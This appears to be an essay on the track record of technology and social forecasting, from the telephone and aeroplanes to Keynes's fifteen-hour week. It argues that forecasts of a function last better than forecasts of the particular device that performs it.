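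Forster's devices can also be judged loosely or strictly. He was right about the glowing plate if it only has to be a hand-held screen for talking to people far away, but wrong if the details count, because he describes a round blue plate in a room with speaking tubes. A judge who applies one standard throughout will therefore say that he foresaw both the device and the dependence if the standard is loose, and neither if it is strict. The famous pattern appears when a reader judges the dependence loosely and the device strictly, as most readers probably do without noticing.

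### Can anyone grade a social prediction?

Iklé's essay "Can Social Predictions Be Evaluated?" (1967) is about this problem. It appeared in the same issue of *Daedalus* in which Bell called the social future relatively easy to predict, but Iklé was much less confident. He concluded that the question of how to tell a good prediction from a bad one "still defies a clear answer".

Iklé thought that how we should judge a prediction depends partly on what it is for. Accuracy matters for a "guiding prediction", which helps someone choose between courses of action, but a futuristic novel is meant to entertain and only has to seem plausible to its readers. On this view, it is a mistake to judge Forster on accuracy at all. However, Iklé allowed that novels can also guide people, by joining separate forecasts into one picture. Wells had read a popular book by the chemist Frederick Soddy, which suggested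 that somebody would one day unlock the energy in uranium. He combined this idea with his low opinion of the international order and wrote about "atomic bombs" in a 1914 novel.

Iklé also split each social prediction into two parts. A "data-prediction" says what will happen, and a "value-prediction" says what it will mean to the people who live with it. In his examples, a school board planning next year's classes can predict both the number of pupils and whether the rooms will feel crowded. A weather forecaster in 1967 could not say how hot Paris would be on a particular day in July, but could say how uncomfortable a given temperature would make a visitor. A perfume-maker can predict a new chemical's boiling point but not whether it will smell nice. Iklé thought an academic committee on the social impact of technological change would do badly on both parts, and noted that a real committee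 on the subject had been unable to say what its value-predictions were.

Dependence is partly a matter of fact and partly a matter of attitude. A judge can count the shops that no longer keep a cash drawer, but whether this is helplessness or progress depends on the views of the people who live with it. Bellamy and Forster described much the same arrangement, in which music comes down a wire and people lose the skills they no longer use, but Bellamy, unlike Forster, thought it was delightful. A judge who marks a forecast of "unhealthy reliance" as correct is partly rewarding the forecaster for guessing later people's attitudes, or perhaps just for sharing the judge's own.

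Iklé also noticed that forecasters tend to choose subjects that already bother them, which would be a problem even with a perfect scoring system. He pointed out that the agenda of Bell's own commission was almost identical to the "Great Society" programme that President Johnson had announced the year before. An issue that looks trivial when the forecast is made may later become one of the most serious, and there will be no forecast about it to score. He suspected the reverse could happen too, and that by 2000 people might take as little notice of a new feat in space as Americans of the 1960s took of a new dam in Oklahoma.

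Iklé did not think social prediction was hopeless. He cited an April 1937 poll of the New York area in which 62 per cent of respondents said that another great European war would start between 1939 and 1945, and 73 per cent said the United States would not stay neutral. Anyone can score those answers, because the questions had dates and named events. But Iklé chose this poll because it was impressive, so it is also hand-picked.

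### Technical changes and their effects

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) is the closest thing to a fair test. It compares predictions that Americans made in those years with what happened later. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to coming true. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about changes in the technology itself.

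This is a serious problem for the idea that prophets foresee society better than machines. Wise compared the two types of prediction directly instead of starting from famous successes, and the result supports Asimov. But his categories are not the same as device and dependence. A technical change could be a new function, such as flight, rather than a particular machine. An effect could be anything a technology does to people's lives, including quieter streets or fewer servants as well as dependence.

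Part of such a gap may also be arithmetic, because a prediction about a technology's effect fails if the technology never arrives. Suppose that 45 per cent of predicted technologies arrive, and that 60 per cent of those have the predicted effect. Only 27 per cent of the predictions about effects will come true, even though forecasters predicted the effects of the technologies that did arrive more reliably than they predicted which technologies would arrive. A prediction about dependence could avoid this problem if it concerned a function that several machines might perform. A fair test would therefore have to separate predictions tied to one machine from those tied to a function.

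Wise's results varied so much by subject that choosing a single area could make forecasters look very accurate or very inaccurate. He sorted the forecasts into 18 technological areas, and *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, a section of a technology management textbook, gives some of his figures. Forecasters were right in 4 of 22 forecasts about housing (18 per cent) and 14 of 18 about new materials (78 per cent). The median area scored 45 per cent, and the middle half of the areas scored between 38 and 51 per cent.

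Wise found that predictions that things would stay the same did no better or worse than predictions of change. Accuracy had at best a weak relationship with general technical knowledge and none with specialist knowledge of the subject. Luu came to nearly the opposite conclusion about expertise, because the accurate predictors he studied knew their subjects in depth. But he chose them from memory, already knowing they were good, and he admits that this may have biased the result. Wise's finding deserves more weight as a general rule, although Luu may be right about the few experts who keep checking their own mistakes.

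The researcher Luke Muehlhauser formed an opinion close to Wise's after tracking down many old predictions and reading histories of invention. He wrote in the online post *Futurism's Track Record* that educated people in general greatly underestimate what will be technically possible. Futurists do much better, as long as they respect known physics, although they often expect things too soon. But they show little ability to predict a technology's long-term social consequences, or which feasible machines will make commercial sense and become popular.

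This was Muehlhauser's impression, and he said that a systematic survey would be better. Still, it explains how both camps can have a point. It is fairly easy to foresee that someone could build a flying machine, but much harder to foresee which one people will buy. If "device" means a feasible machine, forecasters predict devices better than social effects. If it means the winning product, as it usually does when people laugh at Bush's microfilm desk, forecasters do badly on both, and Muehlhauser gives no reason to think they do better on dependence.

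A commenter on the same post offered airships as an example. People had the idea in the late seventeenth century, and a prototype flew in the middle of the nineteenth. In between, many authors described how airships would change war and travel, and nearly all of them were wrong. Airships were poor at capturing cities and sinking navies, and far more dangerous for passengers than aeroplanes. People misjudged these effects because they depended on the strength of the frame and the drag of the wind, which nobody could have worked out from the general idea of an airship.

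The physicist and futurist Gerard O'Neill argued in *2081* (1981) that Kipling, Verne, Wells and Bellamy had overestimated social and political change and underestimated technology. He tried to correct for this, and predicted that there would be many space colonies by about 2010. Luu found that every O'Neill prediction he could check was wrong.

### What makes a forecast come true?

The best-known list of technology forecasts is in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000* (1967), which named 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts from industry and universities to judge them separately. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes the experts' five-point scale, which ran from 1 ("Bingo", a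 remarkable prediction that had materialised) through 2 (a good prediction that had materialised) and 3 ("Not Yet") to 5 ("What?", short for "What were they thinking?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average score was 2 or better.

About 45 of the 100 forecasts were right. Albright grouped all the forecasts into nine fields and found that about 80 per cent of the ones about computers and communication were right, compared with fewer than about half in every other field. He attributed the difference to trends already visible in 1967. Computing and communication equipment was steadily getting better and cheaper, and the lower prices let more people experiment with it, which kept the trend going.

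The experts gave their highest rating to Kahn and Wiener's forecast of cheap, high-capacity communication, worldwide and local, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes". The forecast committed to a function and only guessed at the device. Other successes were the pervasive use of computers in business and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. Among the worst forecasts were human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. But inexpensive defence against ballistic missiles also did very badly, so forecasting a function instead of a device does not guarantee success.

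Muehlhauser thought Kahn and Wiener had been badly overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their list. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would accept even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". Muehlhauser calculated that this meant probabilities between about 17 and 83 per cent. If everything on the main list was more likely than the items on the second, each should have had a better than 83 per cent chance, but fewer than half came true.

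In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye and colleagues (2013) tested whether nine features of a forecast affected its accuracy, and found a statistically significant effect only for the method and the time horizon. Near-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones, and numerical methods were more accurate than opinion. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while numerical methods were best at predicting when. Forecasts about computers and robots were again more accurate than the rest, but the researchers could not tell why from the data.

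A related 2012 report by Carie Mullins for the Tauri Group, a consultancy, covered methods closer to prophecy and checked 2,092 forecasts that were specific enough to verify. *Some historical evaluations of forecasting* reports that six of the eight methods did better than random guessing. Mullins could not show a statistically reliable advantage for the other two, which were describing trends in words, and gaming and scenarios, which means playing out a possible future or writing it as a connected story. This weakens the case for prophecy, because a prophecy is also a connected story, usually written without the analysis that goes into a professional scenario.

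The comparison with guessing is less reliable than it sounds. A random guess at a question with two possible answers will be right half the time, but there are no natural odds on whether a company will sell a certain kind of robot by 2005, so a researcher has to invent them. Open Philanthropy was not convinced by the models of random guessing used by Fye and colleagues and in Mullins's 2018 follow-up study.

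### Details and the big picture

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how well past thinkers had described the distant future, because he was deciding how seriously to take long-range forecasts about AI. To avoid choosing people who were famous for being right, he picked the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to score their predictions. According to his blog, Cold Takes, Arb collected as much of their nonfiction as it could find, extracted the predictions, and paid contractors to help judge hundreds of them.

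Arb ignored the stories, so the test did not cover the work the writers were famous for. Arb marked each prediction as unambiguously right, unambiguously wrong, or an ambiguous case or near miss. Asimov got about half right, Clarke did about as well, and Heinlein got about 35 per cent. Karnofsky thought Asimov's successes were the most impressive and several of Heinlein's were too easy, such as his prediction that nobody would travel through time. Leech (2022) concluded in Arb's report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

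Asimov's errors were often about people. Scientific American reviewed his 1964 predictions and found that several failed for lack of will, not technology. For example, he expected a worldwide campaign for birth control but underestimated the opposition. He also expected large solar power stations in the desert, which politics and money delayed. He didn't foresee the internet, so he could hardly have foreseen dependence on it.

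Luu examined the eight people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists who had made enough predictions to assess, and marked those predictions strictly as written. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 per cent on the part of his book *Visions* (1997) that Luu read. The business speaker Patrick Dixon scored highest, with 10 per cent for *Futurewise* (1998). Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970) was mostly too vague to mark, but Luu noticed that Toffler often called a trend important just before it stopped.

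Two of the eight, Dixon and John Naisbitt, did better on the big picture than on details. For *Megatrends* (1982), Naisbitt counted newspaper stories to find out which subjects were growing. The only concrete prediction Luu found in the book was wrong, but its general direction was often right, as in the chapter on the shift from an industrial to an information society. Getting the structure right and the detail wrong looks like what Bell would have expected.

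It is weak support, however, because a general impression is much easier to get right than a detail. Luu scored nine predictions about computing that the software engineer Steve Yegge made in 2004. Yegge got 4.5 out of 9 when Luu judged the predictions as written, and between 7 and 8 when Luu gave credit for being right about the general direction. If big-picture forecasts are always scored more generously than detailed ones, they will tend to look more accurate.

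Most of Luu's futurists were wrong about how society would change, as well as about the details. They expected people to live underground or under the sea, or to enjoy a life of leisure while computers ran everything. Kurzweil wrongly expected self-driving cars by 2010 and medicine that would add more than a year to life expectancy every year from about 2011.

Dixon's mistakes show how a correct trend can lead to a wrong conclusion about how people will live. He saw that phone lines were becoming cheaper and concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005. He was right about the price, and he also predicted the spread of mobile phones, but he did not see that they would remove the need for extra lines.

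Some of the most accurate people in Luu's post were Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives of the 1990s, whose internal memos became public through a court case. They foresaw that the web browser would become a platform for other software, as Windows was, and that Microsoft could lose control of the market as a result. This is a prediction about infrastructure and who would own it, which Forster and Bellamy got wrong. But the executives were predicting only a few years ahead, in an industry they helped to run, and their memos gave no dates that would let Luu calculate a percentage.

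### The argument over near misses

Karnofsky thought futurists' overall record was respectable, while Luu thought it was terrible. Much of their disagreement was about how to count predictions that were nearly right.

Suppose judges mark 100 predictions and call 35 right, 35 wrong, 15 near misses and 15 too ambiguous to judge. Karnofsky's method leaves out both the near misses and the ambiguous cases, giving a hit rate of 50 per cent. Luu's method leaves out only the ambiguous cases and counts near misses as wrong, giving 41 per cent. A judge who gave credit for anything that might be partly right could report 65 per cent. Luu accepted that, even with stricter marking, Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein would still score much higher than his futurists.

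Karnofsky and Luu also disagreed about Kurzweil. Volunteers had rated 105 of his predictions for 2019 on a scale from true to false, and Karnofsky concluded that 12 per cent were true. Luu objected that this figure came from pooling all the votes, although each volunteer had chosen which predictions to rate. When he averaged the votes for each prediction, only 3 of the 105 were rated true and 32 were rated false.

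His other objections matter more for dependence. He listed statements that Arb had marked as unambiguously right but that he did not consider predictions. One was a string of questions about whether computers would make sport too predictable to be interesting. Another said that society "may well" make full use of the computer's power to encourage creativity, and another that the effects of waste and pollution would become more apparent. All of these are about social effects, and it is hard to imagine an outcome that would force a judge to mark them wrong. Comparing devices with social effects using Arb's marks would therefore unfairly favor the social effects.

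Arb offered readers five dollars for each entry they persuaded it to change. One reader challenged the mark for Heinlein's prediction that a continent-wide radar net and an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb had marked this correct because planes have autopilots. Its data collector agreed that this was too generous and changed the mark to "ambiguous", but the reader still thought the prediction was wrong. Heinlein was right that machines would do much of the flying and wrong that a single system would control them, so the mark depends on whether one scores the function or the infrastructure.

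These choices remain when the work is automated. For *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer gave a language model one of Asimov's newspaper articles and asked it to find and score the predictions, using nearly the same marking scheme as Arb. Ten of the predictions matched ones that Arb had found, and seven of those ten got the same score. Where the scores differed, the model was generally harsher. An earlier model found anywhere from 6 to 17 predictions in the same article on different attempts, so even the total needed to calculate an accuracy rate was uncertain.

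The model also missed four of Arb's predictions, including two about birth rates and policies to reduce them. Spicer thought this was because he had told the model to look only for predictions related to technology. The instruction was reasonable, since Arb's study was about technology, but it shows how easily social predictions can drop out of a sample before anyone judges them.

### Where dependence appears in the samples

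None of these researchers assessed forecasts of dependence separately. The closest success on Kahn and Wiener's list is "pervasive business use of computers", which forecasts wide use but not how much harm a failure would cause or whether anyone would still know how to keep the accounts on paper. If it counted as a forecast of dependence, so would any other forecast of wide use.

The rules for choosing forecasts may also have removed the ones that matter most here. Mullins kept only forecasts specific enough to check, and forecasts about dependence rarely are. Leaving out vague forecasts is the right way to measure accuracy, but it means the samples cannot show whether the vague ones about dependence were insightful or just too vague to be proved wrong.

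Social forecasts can be precise. Open Philanthropy cites a 1987 forecast that 52.0 per cent of German women aged 15 to 64 would be in registered employment in 1990. A forecaster could be just as precise about dependence, predicting that by a certain year nine out of ten supermarkets will have to stop selling within an hour of losing their network connection. That prediction would be much easier to prove wrong than Forster's.

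A forecaster can also get a high hit rate by making only easy predictions. The economist Bryan Caplan won all 23 of the bets that Luu counted, mostly by waiting for someone else to make a rash prediction and betting against it. Prophets of dependence may have a similar advantage. Once a technology is common, people usually rearrange their lives around it, so someone who said "people will find this hard to give up" about every popular invention might do very well without any foresight. The studies of Wise, Albright and Arb don't compare the prophets with such a person, so they can't show that the prophets did better.

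Luu's survey contains one direct piece of evidence about dependence. Several of his futurists predicted an extreme form of just-in-time delivery, in which goods arrive exactly when someone needs them and nobody has to keep large stocks. They described the savings, but Luu found that none of the futurists in the survey mentioned that such a system leaves people with little to fall back on when deliveries stop. When Covid-19 disrupted supply chains from 2020, many industries ran short of parts, even though the real system was much less extreme than the predicted one.

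## Which predicted social effects never arrived?

Wise found that forecasters predicted the effects of technology less accurately than the technology itself, but some of those effects may not have happened because the machine behind them never arrived. Forecasts about machines that already existed are a better test of social foresight. By 1880 a shopkeeper in a large American city could rent a telephone, and by 1910 large crowds had watched aeroplanes fly, so anyone who then predicted how these machines would change society only had to get the social effects right.

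### The telephone

Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, made the fullest study of such forecasts. He collected predictions about the telephone written between 1876, when Alexander Graham Bell patented it, and the Second World War, and asked with a century's hindsight which were good, which were wrong and why. Book and Frontani (2002), in *Forecasting the Internet*, later applied his method to another technology and reported that his collection held 186 predictions over 65 years.

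Pool sorted the predictions into four types. Type A covers how people will use the telephone. Type B covers a use and the social change that will come with it. Type C covers what will happen to society once telephones are common, without naming a particular use, and type D covers everything else. Few of the forecasters had studied the market. Pool also found that visionary writing about the telephone stopped once a significant number of American homes had one. His collection therefore has more material from the years when telephones were rare than from the years when dependence on them would have been easiest to see.

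Bell made one of the best forecasts. In March 1878 he wrote from London to the investors in a new telephone company, describing wires that would run under or above the streets and join houses, shops and factories to a central office, which could connect any two of them. Other wires would join the offices of different cities. He admitted that the plan was "impracticable at the present moment". The first telephone exchange had only just opened, and most customers still rented telephones in pairs to link two places, such as a house and a shop. Bell was right about the function and the infrastructure decades before such a network covered the country.

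The forecasters who expected the telephone to become a necessity were right in the end, but in American homes it took much longer than 50 years. According to Elon University, whose history of the telephone draws on Pool's 1983 book, the telephone was indispensable in the United States within 50 years of its invention. That was surely true for stockbrokers and doctors, but only about four in ten American households had a telephone in 1930, and by 1933, as incomes fell, the share was closer to three in ten. Families who could not manage without a telephone would not have given it up so readily. Even in 1975, when a fire at an exchange cut off some 300 blocks of Manhattan for 23 days, many residents felt isolated but some found life less hectic.

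Others predicted that the telephone would let people leave the cities and work more flexibly. Pool (1980), in *Communications Technology and Land Use*, described the opposite happening first. Around 1900, the telephone let managers work away from the factory, so firms moved their offices out of their works and clustered them downtown. By the middle of the century, when the telephone was more flexible and nearly everyone could get one, homes and workplaces moved out of the centre, some of them beyond the suburbs. A prediction of dispersal made in 1900 therefore took decades to come true. The car also contributed a good deal, and it is hard to say how much of the dispersal was due to the telephone. Moss (1998), in *Technology and Cities*, still argued that telecommunications could either concentrate economic activity or spread it out.

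The clearest failure was the forecast that the telephone would defeat crime. It had some basis, since a householder could call the police at once and the police could warn the next town about a fugitive, but the forecasters overlooked that criminals could rent telephones too. In the 1920s Roy Olmstead, a former Seattle police lieutenant, ran a large liquor-smuggling business by telephone. Federal agents caught him by tapping his lines.

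Forecasters had both hopes and fears for the telephone. Elon University's list of forecasts from Pool's book includes predictions that it would aid the police, increase crime, bring people closer together and spoil the art of letter writing. On privacy, both the hope and the fear came true. A call replaced the unexpected visit from a relative, but operators and neighbours on a shared line could listen in. Forecasters also expected the post office to lose business, but American mail grew from about 7 billion pieces in 1900 to 213 billion in 2006. Only then did it begin a long fall, mostly because of the Internet.

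### Who did better, and why

Pool observed that journalists and reformers had forecast the end of crime, while the telephone's developers and experts in law enforcement had not. He thought the best forecasts came from people who could consider the technology and the market together. Someone renting out telephones has to work out what the wire costs, who will pay for it and what those customers do now, and loses money if he is wrong. A reformer starts with an evil and hopes the new machine will cure it, and a journalist who predicts the end of burglary loses nothing if it continues.

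This account of the crime forecasts is persuasive, but it is much weaker as a general rule about developers. In 1876 William Orton was president of Western Union, which had more than seven thousand telegraph offices and handled nearly 20 million messages a year. He turned down Bell's patents at $100,000, according to American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight*. In 1879 Theodore Vail told the Bell company's agents to expect a "grand telephonic system" connecting the cities. According to *The Expansion of the Business*, a chapter from an old history of the industry, most telephone men thought this was just talk and saw no future for the telephone except over short distances. Vail and Bell are remembered because they were right, and they were also in a position to build what they had forecast.

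Other developers misjudged how people would use their technology. In Budapest in 1893, Theodore Puskas started a telephone newspaper, which read out news, stock prices and parliamentary reports during the day and relayed concerts and plays in the evening. It eventually had more than six thousand subscribers, but radio later did the job better. Book and Frontani also mention a study in which high-school seniors predicted which technologies would succeed as well as industry experts and academics did. Knowing the business may help a forecaster avoid wild claims about society, but it doesn't reliably help them predict which technology will succeed.

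Pool was more disturbed that historians, social scientists and journalists had produced very few significant forecasts, or even analyses, of the telephone's effects on society. Heinlein made a similar complaint about the car, but Pool had actually looked for such work. Pool also warned against judging the forecasters too harshly, since he found explaining the past almost as difficult as predicting the future.

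### Aeroplanes and surprise attacks

The hope that flight would end war is older than the aeroplane. Victor Hugo wrote to the balloonist Nadar in 1864 that steerable flight would abolish frontiers, and armies with them. Orville Wright's version was more careful, but it had already failed when he recalled, in a letter of June 1917, that he and his brother Wilbur had expected their invention to "make further wars practically impossible".

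Wright argued that aeroplanes would let each government watch the other's troops, so neither could win by surprise. Each would then have to wear its enemy down, and no government would start such a war against an opponent of equal size. The French Peace Society found this convincing enough to give the brothers medals.

The first two steps held up fairly well. In September 1914 Allied airmen saw the German army turning east of Paris, which helped the French to counter-attack on the Marne, and the war in the west did become a war of attrition. The third step failed, as governments went to war anyway, many of them expecting it to be short, and kept fighting when it wasn't. Wright's own remedy in 1917 was to give the Allies enough aeroplanes to drive the German ones away and so stop German reconnaissance from the air. That would have restored the advantage he had hoped aeroplanes would remove.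 In 1941 Japanese aircraft carried out the surprise attack on Pearl Harbor.

The Wrights should have foreseen bombing. In 1899 governments at The Hague had agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons, and Wells's novel *The War in the Air* (1908) described a German air fleet bombing New York. Wells was right that aircraft would destroy cities but wrong that civilisation would collapse as a result. At about the same time, then, people predicted that aircraft would bring universal peace and that they would bring universal ruin.

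Fear of nuclear weapons was the main thing restraining the American and Soviet governments in the 1970s, but spy satellites did something close to what the Wrights had in mind. The arms treaties of that decade relied on each side being able to count the other's missiles from above, so satellites helped both governments keep agreements they already wanted.

### Marconi's ridiculous war

Wireless telegraphy pioneer Guglielmo Marconi told *Technical World Magazine* in 1912 that the wireless era would "make war impossible, because it will make war ridiculous". According to Logan in *Marconi Hoped the Wireless Telegraph Would Make War 'Ridiculous,' Was Adorable*, Marconi based this prediction on better communication and more efficient sharing of energy.

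Marconi's social predictions depended mostly on changes in energy supply. He expected wireless to carry power as well as messages, and within two generations to heat and light buildings and even fertilise fields. Water and wind would supply the power. Governments would have to own such important sources of energy, and would then take over railways, ships, mills and factories. He said he was not a socialist, but he thought invention would bring about most of what socialists wanted and leave nobody with a reason to fight.

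Most of Marconi's forecast failed because wireless power on that scale never arrived. He was talking about the wireless telegraph, which already existed, but the social effects he predicted depended on a device that nobody had built. The same problem may explain why many of the predicted effects in Wise's sample failed. Public ownership did spread in many countries, but for other reasons, and it didn't stop them from fighting.

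We can judge the part about communication separately, because radio did spread across the world. Armies and navies were among its first users. Marconi had demonstrated his equipment to British officers in 1896, and the first issue of The Marconigraph, a monthly magazine of wireless telegraphy, included an article called "Wireless in the War Game" in 1912, the year of his forecast. In August 1914 Russian commanders in East Prussia sent uncoded orders by radio, and the Germans listened in and destroyed a Russian army at Tannenberg. On the night of 31 August 1939, German agents staged a fake Polish attack on a radio station at Gleiwitz to give Hitler a pretext for invading Poland.

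John J. Carty, AT&T's chief engineer, made the same forecast about the telephone, which is a fairer test because the device needed nothing added to it. He predicted a world telephone system that would oblige people to adopt a common language, or at least to understand one another's, and would join them "into one brotherhood". The world system came, and English now serves as something like a common language for business and science, but the brotherhood did not follow. Carty was a developer with a business to run, so he is another exception to Pool's rule. He and Marconi both assumed that nations fight because they cannot talk to each other, yet the governments of 1914 exchanged telegrams until the last hours of peace, with some governments only making threats.

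### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

The economist John Maynard Keynes published "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren" in 1930, when the Depression had convinced many people that growth was over. He forecast that within a hundred years the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high, if they avoided major wars and large increases in population. By then, he predicted, people would have met their absolute needs, the ones we feel regardless of what others have. He thought most people would still want some work, so he suggested sharing what remained in "three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week".

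Keynes's hundred years run until 2030, but the first half of his forecast has already come true. Output per person has risen more than fourfold in Britain since 1930, and by more in the United States, despite a world war and a large rise in population. He also thought that within his readers' lifetimes farming, mining and manufacturing might need only a quarter of the labour they then used. That was about right for farming in the rich countries.

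The working week has not shrunk to match. Full-time workers in most rich countries still work about 40 hours a week. Germans have about the shortest working year of any rich country, at roughly 1,340 hours per worker, including part-timers, which averages about 26 hours a week over 52 weeks.

The fifteen-hour week never arrived partly because the growth Keynes expected was not enough to provide both it and the living standards he predicted. A full-time week in 1930 was about 48 hours. If people cut it to 15 while their standard of living rose fourfold, and the same share of them worked, each hour would have to produce nearly 13 times as much (4 × 48 ÷ 15 = 12.8). For an eightfold rise, it would have to produce about 26 times as much. In the United States, output per hour has risen roughly sevenfold. The growth Keynes expected could have allowed a fifteen-hour week with a smaller rise in living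 standards, or the full rise with a longer week.

People were often free to choose the shorter week, but most didn't. Keynes foresaw a possible reason when he distinguished absolute needs from relative ones, which we feel only because satisfying them lifts us above our neighbours. He allowed that relative needs might have no limit, but then set them aside. In other cases, workers didn't get to choose for themselves. In December 1930 the cereal maker Kellogg put most of its workers in Battle Creek, Michigan, on six-hour shifts, and many of them liked the shorter day. Most departments went back to eight hours after the Second World War, and the last six-hour shifts ended in 1985. Some of the leisure also came at other times of life, since people now stay at school longer and many spend twenty years in retirement.

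Keynes also treated absolute needs as a fixed list. In 1930 a family could live decently in most places without a car or a telephone. Today somebody who lives far from work needs a car and somebody looking for a job needs a phone, whether or not these things bring status, and people have to work to pay for them. If this largely explains why the leisure Keynes predicted never arrived, his forecast failed partly because he did not foresee dependence.

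### Did forecasts of dependence do better?

The Wrights, Marconi and Carty all knew the machines they wrote about, but their forecasts of peace were wrong. Hopes for democracy have a similar history. In a 1995 *Wired* article, later logged in Elon University's database of predictions, a writer recalled that enthusiasts 75 years earlier had expected radio to give citizens control of a remote political process. He concluded that radio had perhaps been the wrong technology, but that "the Web and the Net may well be" the right one. Unlike Bellamy's and Forster's wires, the Web did let ordinary people publish. But Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties worldwide, has reported a decline in global freedom every year since the mid-2000s.

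Predicted moral effects are harder to check. In 1926 a committee of the Knights of Columbus, a Catholic men's society, asked its members to discuss whether the telephone made men "more active or more lazy", and whether it was breaking up home life and the old habit of visiting friends. No answer to the first question could be proved right or wrong. The sociologist Claude Fischer's study of three Californian towns bears on the second. He concluded that people had used the telephone mostly to keep up the friendships and habits they already had.

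Social forecasts that were not tied to a particular machine did no better. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Don't Blame the Future* records that the essayists of 1892 expected that by the 1990s the United States would need no standing army, taxes would be minimal, and simpler laws would put two-thirds of lawyers out of work. The country now has more than 1.3 million lawyers. American Heritage reviewed the same essays and found that the writers were usually right when they kept to technical or economic questions. The shipping owner William R. Grace, for example, predicted that American manufacturers would be able to compete with Europe's.

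Against this, forecasters of dependence have had a few successes. Carty argued in 1908 that the skyscraper could not exist without the telephone, because the lifts needed for all the messengers would leave no room for offices. He was probably right, but like Butler's dare, his claim was about his own time. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who feared that writing would weaken people's memories. Book and Frontani count this among the early forecasts about communication, and mention that people later had the same worry about printing. The king was right that people would stop memorising what they could look up, and most societies now could not function without written records, but his belief that people would become less wise was wrong, or at least remains unproven.

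Forecasts of dependence did better than forecasts of peace, but there are too few cases to settle the matter. Two or three forecasts of dependence and a handful of well-known forecasts of peace, some chosen because they failed so completely, are not enough to calculate a hit rate for either. The two kinds of forecast are also judged unevenly, since one large war refutes a forecast of universal peace, while a forecast that people will need telephones can take sixty years to come true and still count as correct.

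Dependence may still be easier to foresee than peace or shorter hours. Peace requires governments that distrust each other to hold back at the same time, shorter hours require employers and workers to agree on them, and the defeat of crime required criminals not to use the telephone. Dependence requires only that households and firms, one at a time, keep choosing what is convenient, without anyone intending the result. If so, forecasts should do worst where the predicted effect requires restraint or agreement, as it did in the failures above.

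People may not come to depend on a machine even when it works. In 1969 Fredric Appel crossed the English Channel for *National Geographic* on a hovercraft that could carry 254 passengers and 30 cars, and took it as a symbol of the coming revolution in transport. He also described small "people capsules", controlled by a central computer, that would carry passengers through cities. More than 30 such systems were then in development. According to the Department of Transportation's history, people movers of this sort have done well in theme parks, but few cities adopted them. The hovercraft service across the Channel closed in 2000, and its passengers took ferries or the tunnel instead.

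## Why is a function easier to foresee than the device that performs it?

A 1969 forecast that travellers would soon cross the English Channel faster, and with their cars, was right and still is, but a forecast that they would cross by hovercraft was right for about thirty years.

Forecasts of functions last better than forecasts of devices, probably for three reasons. Several devices can usually do the same job. People find a detailed forecast more convincing than a plain one, although it is less likely to come true, so forecasters are tempted to describe a device. Luck also helps determine which device succeeds.

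### One job, several machines

The American sociologist S. Colum Gilfillan based a method of forecasting on the existence of rival devices. He began by studying old prophecies in his 1920 master's thesis, "Successful Social Prophecy in the Past" (Ballandonne, 2017, *On Geniuses and Heroes*). He then studied the history of the ship and concluded in 1935 that inventions grow by small additions from many people, much as living things evolve. If so, the death or bankruptcy of one inventor matters little, because others are already working towards the same goal, often by other means.

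Gilfillan called such rival means "functionally equivalent inventions", according to *Innovation Without the Word* (Godin, 2010), a study of his colleague William Ogburn. He therefore advised forecasters to predict the function, which any of several inventions might perform, without specifying the device. He also told them to look for separate trends that pointed to the same conclusion, and to express doubt when the trends disagreed.

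A forecaster in 1930 could have predicted that airliners would land in fog without knowing how they would do it. By about then, pilots could follow a radio beam to a point above the airport, but they could not see the ground. According to Time's *Fog Eye*, experimenters had tried very sensitive altimeters and radio signals that the pilot could hear. The inventor John Hays Hammond Jr. proposed three radio compass stations, a television transmitter and an exact model of the airport, so that the pilot could "see" the hidden field. A later article, Time's *Blind Landing*, described a United Airlines method that combined two familiar mechanisms and produced 24 perfect landings in every 25 attempts. The system that airports eventually adopted uses one radio beam to line the aircraft up with the runway and another to set its angle of descent.

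### The arithmetic of alternatives and details

Suppose three teams are trying to solve a problem by different methods, and each has a 40 per cent chance of success, whatever happens to the others. The chance that all three fail is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 78 per cent. A forecaster who predicts the function therefore has a 78 per cent chance of being right, compared with 40 per cent for one who predicts that a particular method will work. If only one method can become the standard, and all three are equally likely to, the chance of naming it correctly is about 26 per cent.

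Predicting a function is safer when there are more ways to achieve it. In *Invention and the Patent System*, a study for a committee of the US Congress, Gilfillan (1964) mentioned that researchers had started on five ways of making uranium explosive and carried three of them through. If five independent routes each had a 40 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works would be 92 per cent.

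Real routes to the function are seldom independent, however, and the advantage shrinks when they share an obstacle. Suppose all three methods need a better battery, there is an even chance that somebody makes one, and each method would then have an 80 per cent chance of working. Each method still has a 40 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls from 78 per cent to about 50. Flying cars may be an example. Inventors have tried folding wings, rotors and ducted fans, but every design has to lift a heavy vehicle safely and quietly over people's houses, so forecasts of the function have failed along with forecasts of the machines.

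The more details a prediction includes, the less likely it is to be right in full. If it depends on five independent details, each with a 70 per cent chance of being right, it has only a 17 per cent chance (0.7⁵). If the details tend to occur together, the chance is higher, but it can't exceed that of the least likely detail. Bush foresaw a real function with his memex, but to be right about the device he needed the desk, the microfilm, the slanting screens and the delivery by post all to be adopted.

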